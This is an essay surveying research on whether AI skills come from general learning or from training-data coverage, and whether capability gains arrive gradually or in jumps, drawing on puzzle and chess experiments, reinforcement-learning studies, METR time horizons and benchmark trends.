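A developer can raise a model's score on a task by training it on examples of that task or by making it better at learning in general, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. The *elicitation* hypothesis is that training gives a model a general ability, and data about a particular task mostly gets the model to apply that ability to the task. The *coverage* hypothesis is that a model learns each skill only to the extent that its training data cover it. Elicitation fits the view that intelligence rests on a few insights, while coverage fits Hanson's claim that competence is mostly content.

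The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, puts the coverage hypothesis into mathematical form. He places tasks along a line and assumes that a model has the right answers at scattered points. Between two such points, a and b, the model can only interpolate, and its expected squared error at x is

(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is 0.5 in the middle of a gap 2 units wide and 2 in the middle of a gap 8 units wide. If the line alternates between these two widths, the average gap is 5 units. But a random task falls in a wide gap 80 percent of the time, so the average user faces a gap of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 units. Doubling the number of known points halves every gap and every error, but users still land in the wider gaps 80 percent of the time. In this model, scale improves average performance but leaves it just as uneven. Gans wanted to explain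 when people should rely on AI, and he assumes the coverage hypothesis instead of testing it. The correct answers in his model follow a random walk, so there is no general rule for an AI to discover.

Some failures fit the elicitation explanation better. Murray and Qi (2026) report that when someone asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The model could do the sum. Developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach some behaviour, and Murray and Qi think that a feature of the question triggered a habit of rebuttal learned from this data. To tell a missing skill from an unused one, researchers need to know exactly what a model was trained on, which is easiest with a small model and an artificial task.

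### Hard puzzles solved, easy ones failed

In the 15-puzzle, a player puts numbered tiles in order by sliding them around a four-by-four grid with one empty square. Aatish Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, wrote each puzzle and its solution as a sequence of tokens. The first 16 tokens describe the board, the next ones name the tiles to move, in order, and a full stop marks the end. Bhatia had an ordinary program solve a million random boards and trained a GPT-style transformer only on those solutions.

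The trained model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, or 99.9 percent. On 2,996 of them, it made exactly the moves that the teaching program would have made, and it solved the other two by a different route. It could not have reached this score by memorising solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards and the model's training used only a million starting boards.

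Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made several moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 percent.

The training data explain this. Nearly all random boards are thoroughly scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none.

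Yet every one of the million solutions passes through a board that is one move from the end, so the model had plenty of practice at finishing. But it almost certainly never saw a nearly finished board at the *start* of a sentence. If it had learned to work out the current board and choose the next move, the easy puzzle would have been no harder than the end of a long one. It had learned something much more general than a list of answers but narrower than the rule a person would give.

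This is good evidence for the coverage explanation, though only in a model trained on a single task. We would learn more from knowing how many easy boards must be added to the training data to fix the problem. If a hundred were enough, the model already had nearly the whole skill, but if it needed hundreds of thousands, handling easy boards would be almost a separate skill.

General-purpose language models have had the opposite problem. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four of them the three-by-three version of the puzzle without letting them run code. Even when a separate program supplied only legal moves, none solved a single puzzle. Newer models may do better, and a model that can run code could write a short search program, a task much closer to what developers train models to do.

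### Functions inside and outside the training mix

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni of Google DeepMind had found a similar pattern in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023). They trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on sequences of input-output pairs. Each sequence came from a new mathematical function, and the model had to predict the next output from the earlier pairs. This is a simple version of *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed.

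In one experiment, half of a model's training functions were weighted sums of 20 inputs, and the other half were weighted sums of only two of the 20. Given 16 examples of a new function of either kind, the model did about as well as one trained on that kind alone. But models trained on only one kind did badly on the other, even though both kinds are weighted sums.

In another experiment, the model trained on straight lines and waves. It could continue either one, but its predictions became erratic when the examples came from a weighted average of the two, a wave running along a slope. It handled wave frequencies that were uncommon in training but failed as they became extremely rare.

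Yadlowsky and colleagues say it is unclear how this carries over to language. They tried a version of the experiment with tokens instead of continuous numbers and could not get it to train properly. The web also contains at least a little of almost everything, so it is hard to say what lies outside a language model's training mix. Language models can clearly combine familiar things, as when they write a limerick about contract law.

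Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured coverage in much larger systems that connect images with text. They listed 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests, counted how often each one appeared in five training collections, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

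performance ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of examples)

As an invented example, suppose a model recognises 30 percent of pictures of something that appeared 100 times in training, and each tenfold increase in examples adds 10 percentage points. The model would then need a million examples to reach 70 percent. The measured trend remained after the researchers removed 50 million of the 200 million training samples, choosing those most similar to the tests.

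This result is about knowing names as much as having skills. One of the concepts was the tench, a freshwater fish, and no learner, however intelligent, could know what a tench looks like without seeing one or reading a description. The models' weakness is how much data they need, since a person can often recognise a new kind of animal after seeing a picture or two. The comparison between concepts may also overstate the effect of frequency, because rare things, such as unusual species of bird, may be harder to tell apart.

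The amount of training data a skill needs also seems to depend on what else the model has learned. Tong and colleagues trained models on mixed data, and those models needed only a little navigation data to predict what a robot would see.

### What chess data did for GPT-4

Chess is a popular example of the coverage hypothesis. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), an on-stage interview, Karpathy attributed the improvement to someone at OpenAI deciding to add a huge amount of chess data to the pretraining set. Many people had taken it as a sign of general progress. Karpathy hedged his explanation by saying he thought it was public information and that he had seen it on the internet.

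OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) confirms that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher, which is strong club level. But this doesn't show how much chess was in GPT-3.5's training data. GPT-4 was also better at most other things, so some of its improvement at chess may have come from general progress. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have had to train a second GPT-4 without the games.

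The role of training data is easier to see in small chess models. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained three versions of a 25-million-parameter model on pairs of positions and best moves, then tested them on puzzles that a player can win by checkmate in one to three moves.

| Training positions | Correct moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| 13.3 million from puzzles | 81.7% | 98.5% |
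| 54,681 from games played by a chess engine | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| Both | 84.6% | 99.5% |

ChessGPT, a model more than a hundred times larger and trained on games, puzzles and chess websites, found 27.9 percent of the correct moves. Tang concludes that high scores on chess benchmarks come largely from pattern matching and don't show that a model understands the game. But the puzzle-trained model solved positions that were not in its training data, so it had learned patterns that apply to new boards, as Bhatia's model had.

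The version trained on games had 244 times fewer positions and a twentieth as much training. Either difference could explain its failure, so the first two rows do not show that puzzles are better training data than games.

Karpathy also thinks that abilities are uneven partly because some tasks have checkable answers, but that this helps only where developers care enough to train on those tasks. In the same interview, he said that Claude Opus 4.7 could restructure a 100,000-line program but would advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, which would leave the car at home. This is only one anecdote, but missing facts probably don't explain it, since the training data surely included text about cars and car washes. The model may have treated the question as a familiar one about short distances. If so, learning to check the purpose of a question would help it more than seeing more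 text about car washes.

### Evidence that models learn general methods

The experiments with lines and waves used only a few kinds of function, and variety in training data may matter more than quantity. Yadlowsky and colleagues cite 2023 work by Raventós and colleagues, who trained transformers on linear regression and varied the number of different regression problems. A model trained on few problems treated each new one as if it were one it had practised. Once the number of problems passed a threshold, the extra variety led the model to learn a procedure that solved unseen problems almost as well as a standard statistical method.

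The two studies are consistent, because the new regression problems still belonged to the family the model was trained on. Training on varied problems from one family can produce a skill that works across that family. In text, task families overlap, so very broad training might produce something close to a general ability. That possibility is the best reason to doubt that we can learn much about GPT-6 Astra from a model trained only on sliding tiles.

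Two 2024 studies of language models looked for such procedures directly. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi and colleagues found that adding computer code to pretraining improved scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 percent in relative terms, which would raise a score of 50 to about 54. This is real but modest transfer from one field to another.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al.) estimated which pretraining documents most influenced models' answers. For factual questions, those documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical questions, they usually didn't contain the answer but often showed how to do that kind of calculation. The same documents also influenced the answers to many mathematical questions of the same type. The models still depended on data, but a document that demonstrates a method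 can help with far more questions than a document that states one fact.

Fine-tuning provides more direct evidence for elicitation. Barr's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* describes a finding by Hase and colleagues that training pretrained models on hard questions gave no clear advantage over training them on easy ones, even when the test was hard. Hase and colleagues suggested that the easy questions brought out knowledge and skills the models already had. Bhatia's model had no earlier training to draw on, which may be why practice on hard boards didn't help it with easy ones.

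### What reinforcement learning adds

All of that evidence about language models predates the spread of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. If rewarding correct answers in mathematics also made a model better at law or medicine, that would be strong evidence of a general ability. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open models trained to reason and found that most of the models that had improved at mathematics gained little in other fields. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved the model at other tasks, while training it to imitate written solutions often made it worse at them.

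When the training data covered the same subject, the learning method determined whether the skill spread to other fields. That fits the idea that a general insight can add abilities that more content would not. However, the controlled comparison used only one base model. Its pretraining had already covered the other fields, so reinforcement learning may have taught it to make better use of what it had learned in pretraining.

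Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training ever adds an ability or only makes existing ones more reliable. They usually measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but that the base models caught up with or overtook them when both had many attempts. This example uses invented success rates for two problems to show how that can happen.

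| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful, but it has lost a solution that the base model could find and gained none. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens reasoning that the base model already tends to use. But pass@k can overstate a base model's reasoning ability. If the answer is a small whole number, 256 guesses may well include it without any correct reasoning.

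*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) replies that a model can build a new ability by improving at simpler sub-tasks. Suppose a problem needs ten steps and a base model gets each one right 30 percent of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so the ability would seem absent even on a generous test. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 95 percent, the model solves the whole problem 60 percent of the time. Training only made the existing steps more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether an ability means doing the individual steps or solving the whole problem.

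Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the question in chess, where they could control all the data and check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games people played online, then taught them to write out possible continuations before moving. Finally, they rewarded the models for solving puzzles, but only when every move was right.

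On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On harder ones, it more often raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened more wrong moves that were already likely. These effects partly cancelled out. Scores with one attempt rose steadily, while scores with 16 attempts stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly.

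The promoted moves are evidence against pure sharpening, but a model can still sometimes find a move with a probability below 5 percent. If it gave the right move a 4 percent chance, it would find it at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. Reinforcement learning clearly changed which moves the models chose, but the promoted moves are weaker evidence that it taught them moves they could never have found otherwise.

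Reinforcement learning also needs problems of the right difficulty. A model must produce some correct answers for training to reward, but it learns nothing from a problem once every attempt succeeds, so a fixed set of problems becomes less useful as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum that lets a model work up to problems that are too hard for it at first.

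In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) have a program generate new problems throughout training and favour those the model can solve but usually doesn't. If the model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, the problem gets a priority of 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. If it succeeds in all eight or none, the priority is zero. On one task, this method reached a score of 71.8, while competing methods levelled off at 33.3 or below.

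A short program generated the new problems, much as AlphaGo Zero generated its training games by playing itself, so nobody had to collect them. That is one reply to people who think intelligence depends on content and argue that progress stopped when the useful problems ran out. The method works only for tasks in which a program can both write the problems and check the answers, which excludes most of law and medicine.

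The dispute continued into October 2026, when *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested several explanations on one model and a set of hard competition problems. According to the paper's subtitle, reinforcement learning contributes "a few decisions the base model would not make". If that holds for other models, most of the reasoning comes from pretraining, but the few decisions added by reinforcement learning matter a great deal.

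### How much data does a new skill take?

People also need instruction to learn skills such as calculus, yet few would conclude from this that the brain lacks a general way of learning. So the dependence of skills on data doesn't refute the few-insights view. The competing views differ on how much data a learner needs for each new skill, given what it already knows.

The cost varies enormously in these experiments.

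| New skill | Earlier training | Data for the new skill |
|---|---|---|
| Solving scrambled 15-puzzles | None | A million complete solutions |
| Finding checkmates in up to three moves | None | 13.3 million positions |
| Predicting a new function of a familiar kind | About a billion sequences from similar functions | 16 examples |

A model can learn a new task from a handful of examples when the task resembles its earlier training, but it needs a great many when it starts from nothing. People never start from nothing, so the first two rows are a poor comparison with a human beginner, who has years of experience moving objects around before trying a sliding puzzle.

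Language models train on far more words than a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on limited text, allows at most 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. SmolLM3 trained on 11.2 trillion tokens, very roughly 100,000 times as much. The gap is partly because models need more text to learn the same things, and partly because they learn more than a 13-year-old, who has not learned dozens of programming languages or read the world's legal journals. On the competition's tests, which mostly cover grammar and basic language understanding, the best entries of 2023 outperformed some models trained on trillions of words, so much of the extra data is apparently used to learn knowledge and harder skills.

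Chess is a fairer comparison because the skill is the same. Someone who played 20 games a day for ten years, at about 80 moves per game, would see roughly 5.8 million moves. Shen and colleagues pretrained their models on up to about 52 billion tokens. At four tokens per move, that is 13 billion moves, more than 2,000 times as many. The models still rarely solved puzzles in the hardest of the five grades.

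That ratio is rough. The models were small, and larger ones generally learn more from each example. They also had no teacher to explain pins and forks, and one sentence from a coach can replace hundreds of games. Even so, a 2,000-fold gap between the models and an unusually devoted player is hard to explain by a few missing lessons. The gap is some of the better evidence that people have a more efficient way of learning.

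Prior knowledge also helps models learn faster. The more games Shen and colleagues' models had seen in pretraining, the faster they improved during reinforcement learning, and each tenfold increase in games raised the rate of improvement by about the same amount. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. This matches Lenat's argument that a system learns faster the more it knows, so some of the human advantage could come from accumulated knowledge. How much is unclear, because nobody has compared a person and a model that started learning a new skill with the same knowledge.

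## Have gains come gradually or in jumps?

If people have a more efficient way of learning than current models do, discovering it might cause a jump in what AI can do. Many small improvements should produce steadier progress. The pace of past gains is therefore evidence about whether they came from a few large ideas or many small ones, though it is weaker evidence than it first appears.

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, it achieved at once. A jump in computer chess in 2007 was worth a bit over five years, and jumps of more than ten years are rare. Using this scale requires judging how the old trend would have continued. The scale also leaves out measures that start from zero, such as the number of scooters, because the first scooter would count as infinitely many years of progress.

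### The broadest record

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch AI's September 2026 edition, GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 126 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scored 162. Epoch AI later gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. The best score rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning training and has risen by about 14 points a year among models with it.

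The largest steps since 2023 came from GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. The last column shows each step divided by the yearly rate of progress around that time.

| New leader | Released | Points above the previous leader | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
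| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 4.5 | 0.3 |

The GPT-4 row uses an older edition of the index, whose estimates for early models are very uncertain. The last row compares Astra with Claude Fable 5, whose score comes from a different edition. The steps have become smaller and more frequent. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the same pattern. GPT-4 led for about a year, but since then the lead has changed hands 17 times and the median leader has lasted about seven weeks.

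Together, o1-mini and o1 raised the best score by 12.7 points in six months, about two years of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year. A ten-year jump would need 60 points, more than the whole gain from GPT-4 to Astra. The ten-year standard is very hard to meet in a field that already moves this fast, so failing to meet it doesn't show that an idea was small.

### Did reasoning models cause the faster trend?

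Two Epoch AI analyses describe the change in 2024 differently. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two straight lines that had to meet, and found that the rate nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15, five months before o1-mini. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later scores. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of four measures. They showed a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep.

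The April date is weak evidence that something other than reasoning caused the change. In Epoch AI's September edition, the line for reasoning models is 4.7 points above the older line on the day o1-mini came out, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. Extended backwards, the newer line crosses the older one in early February 2024. A method that forces the lines to meet would therefore date the change well before o1-mini's release, even if progress didn't change until then. The LessWrong thread *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* reports a similar early break in another measure, and forcing the lines to meet may also explain some of its estimates.

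"Reasoning" is also a loose name for the change. Epoch AI points out that within a few months, developers began to use more computing power when running models, relied more on reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, where models get only five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures on which it did speed up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically. These results weaken the case that the new idea is a general one, although Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

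### How long a task can a model complete?

The other long record comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50 percent time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR's researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, run the models on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating success to the logarithm of the human time.

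METR time horizons rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a 2026 LessWrong post, estimates that they grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. But the newest values are very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the earlier rate of slightly less than two doublings a year, the increase from 5 hours would have taken anywhere from almost no time to about two years, so this measure can't show whether Opus 4.6 was a jump.

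The horizon may also overstate some gains and understate others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of about 6 minutes in February 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about 30 minutes that October. Part of the apparent burst in 2024 may have come from models improving over a range where tasks barely get harder.

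Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. A score can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. Going from 90 to 99 percent correct adds nine points but also removes nine-tenths of the errors. This looks like an ordinary step on a plot of accuracy and a large one on a logarithmic plot of errors. Measuring gains in years of past progress doesn't solve this problem, because the past rate depends on the same scale.

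### Records after October 2026

In November 2026, METR published an update whose title describes capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

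Companies' figures for real work also show steady gains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents were therefore more successful on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23 percent of the time at least doubled in seven months. Growth of tenfold a year would have almost quadrupled it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam makes the stronger claim that OpenAI's real task horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied.

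The pace of gains also depends on how much work goes into research, and AI now does some of that work. METR spent several weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it found that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and very tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If that is right, gains can speed up because researchers try more ideas, even if no idea is larger than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

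Release schedules can also make gradual gains look like jumps, because outsiders see only the models a company chooses to release, and several months of small improvements can arrive at once. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog TheZvi, Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise the same pace as before. Including the unreleased models makes progress look like it is continuing to accelerate.

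### Benchmarks that moved fast

Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly than the averages. The best score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, rose from about 3 percent in May 2025 to over 90 percent in July 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs these tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best model scored 0.5 percent at release, and by 3 September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent.

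On the same day, the foundation also reported a score of 99.9 percent for Astra with a different *harness*, the software that shows a model the test environment, carries out its actions and manages its record of what has happened. The 62.7 percent came from the standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's models. The harness used for the higher score had features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, the text it can use at any moment. Comparing 0.5 with 99.9 percent would therefore mix the effects of a better model and better supporting software. The difference between Astra's two scores shows how much a harness can matter. If a similar change in harness had come with a new model, people could easily have mistaken the higher score for a leap in intelligence.

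AI Impacts' method can't measure the size of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 because the test had almost no earlier trend. Comparing the scores with the Epoch index is more informative.

| Model | Epoch index | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 155 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 162 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 167 | 62.7% |

The index rose by 12 points in seven months, somewhat faster than its average, but the change was much smaller than the one in the ARC score. Steady improvement can produce a sudden jump in a test score. Test designers choose tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new test often start near zero and then rise quickly once models are almost able to do the tasks.

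### Why steady improvement can look sudden

The earlier example of a ten-step problem, which a model solves only if it gets every step right, also shows how steady improvement can look sudden.

| Chance that one step is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The error rate halves from each row to the next, yet the model goes from nearly always failing to succeeding more often than not. Long tasks depend on chains like this. METR found that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge that single steps require.

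Researchers debated this effect under the name *emergent abilities*. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' results. On a test of short sums, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training computation reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. Many readers took such curves as a sign that scale alone could produce new abilities without warning.

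In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) objected that the scoring often produced the jump. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they instead counted how many digits needed changing, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the apparent cases of emergence involved just two metrics, one of which was exact match. They also produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

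The objection explains many jumps, but those jumps can still matter. A bank needs every digit of a sum to be right, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Users therefore often care about all-or-nothing metrics, even if metrics that give partial credit are a better guide to what changed inside the model. The objection also doesn't show that everything inside a model changes smoothly.

### Many abrupt gains can add up to a smooth curve

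Merrill and colleagues explain equal scaling exponents by proposing that a network learns common tasks before rare ones. Their explanation builds on *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023). In that model, a network has each skill or piece of knowledge either completely or not at all.

If the avoidable loss after learning n skills is 1/n, the eleventh skill lowers it from 1/10 to 1/11, a fall of 9 percent. The 1,001st lowers it by 0.1 percent. The model learns each skill all at once, but a researcher looking at a large model's average loss would see a smooth curve.

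Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem with many subtasks. In each, the network had to determine whether a specific group of digits contained an odd or even number of ones. It learned individual subtasks abruptly, while its average loss fell as a power law. In language models, they found that the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly as models grew, while the loss on others fell gradually. They suggested that predicting the gradual ones draws on several skills at once. That explanation fits the theory, but gradual learning of a single skill would look the same, so the evidence from language models is much weaker than that from the artificial problem.

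The more regular progress is, the better researchers should be able to predict new abilities. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed attempts to predict large models' task scores from those of small models and found predictable scaling in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes in the experiment could alter the whole pattern. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found one reason for this unpredictability. Training the same model from different random starting values can produce two groups, one that learns a skill and one that doesn't. As models get larger, the share that learns the skill can rise smoothly, but someone who trains only one model at each size may see a sudden jump.

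Forecasts of broad averages have done better. The September 2026 trend for the Epoch index, fitted to models released up to June, predicted that the next leading model would score about 165 in early September, with a 90 percent range of 162 to 171. Astra scored 167, well within that range. Epoch AI's eight-curve study found that several accelerating curves predicted almost equally well, so the index is regular enough to forecast a few months ahead but not to show which growth curve it follows.

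### What gradual gains say about insights

Hanson's many small innovations would produce smooth gains, but so would a single idea with a growing budget, as the scaling laws show. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, a developer who uses four times as much computation each year lowers the loss by about 7 percent a year. A developer with a fixed budget who finds eight independent efficiency improvements of 20 percent each year gains the equivalent of 1.2⁸, or 4.3, times as much computation, so the loss falls at almost the same rate. Someone who saw only the two loss curves could not tell which developer had found the improvements. We would also have to examine the budgets and the changes themselves, as studies of algorithmic progress try to do.

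In Michaud and colleagues' model, a network acquires individual pieces of knowledge or skill suddenly, but it acquires all of them through the same learning rule. Even a long series of abrupt new abilities would therefore not show that developers had found a series of insights.

Reasoning training is the clearest example of an insight showing up in the record, because a known change in method coincided with both a jump and a steeper trend. The jump equaled a year or two of progress, depending on how one measures it, about what we would expect from an important but not revolutionary idea. The steeper trend is harder to interpret. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable part of computing budgets. If its share rises from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, it gets a hundredfold increase on top of the budget's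 own growth, and that can't happen again. On this account, one idea produced a small jump and then several years of fast, smooth gains while developers paid to scale it up.

### If the jump has not happened yet

Someone who thinks an insight is still missing can accept all of this and argue that the relevant jump lies ahead. AI Impacts' "one algorithm" argument allows for that, since the jump would come when someone finds the algorithm. In that case, smooth progress with known methods is weak evidence about what an unknown method would do.

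More years of smooth progress can test this reply only slowly. Suppose its defender thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that someone finds the missing idea and causes a jump. The defender would then have expected a 69 percent chance (0.9^3.5) of no jump in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra. A rival who was certain that no jump would come would have put that chance at 100 percent, so the record lowers the odds of the missing-insight version against the rival's view by less than a third. If the defender expected the discovery to take decades, the odds would barely fall.

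The view's riskier prediction is that progress should slow before the jump, as imitation nears the limit of what people have already written. Instead, progress on the index has sped up. A defender can point out that the acceleration is clearest where answers can be checked, and that METR still found models weak at judgement. That defence would be much weaker if, without any new principle of learning, models began to improve just as fast at designing useful evaluations or scoring philosophical arguments.

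Discoveries test the same limit more directly. In late November 2026, TheZvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used as an example of a problem whose simple solution might stay hidden. According to the post, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If other mathematicians confirm the result, it will be hard to argue that language models can't get far beyond existing human knowledge, at least where a program can verify each step. Someone could still defend the limit in fields without such checks, as long as they say in advance which discoveries there would count against it.

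A learning method that needed only a thousandth of the data would be recognisable as a jump even on a disputed scale, but no experiment can show that such a method doesn't exist.
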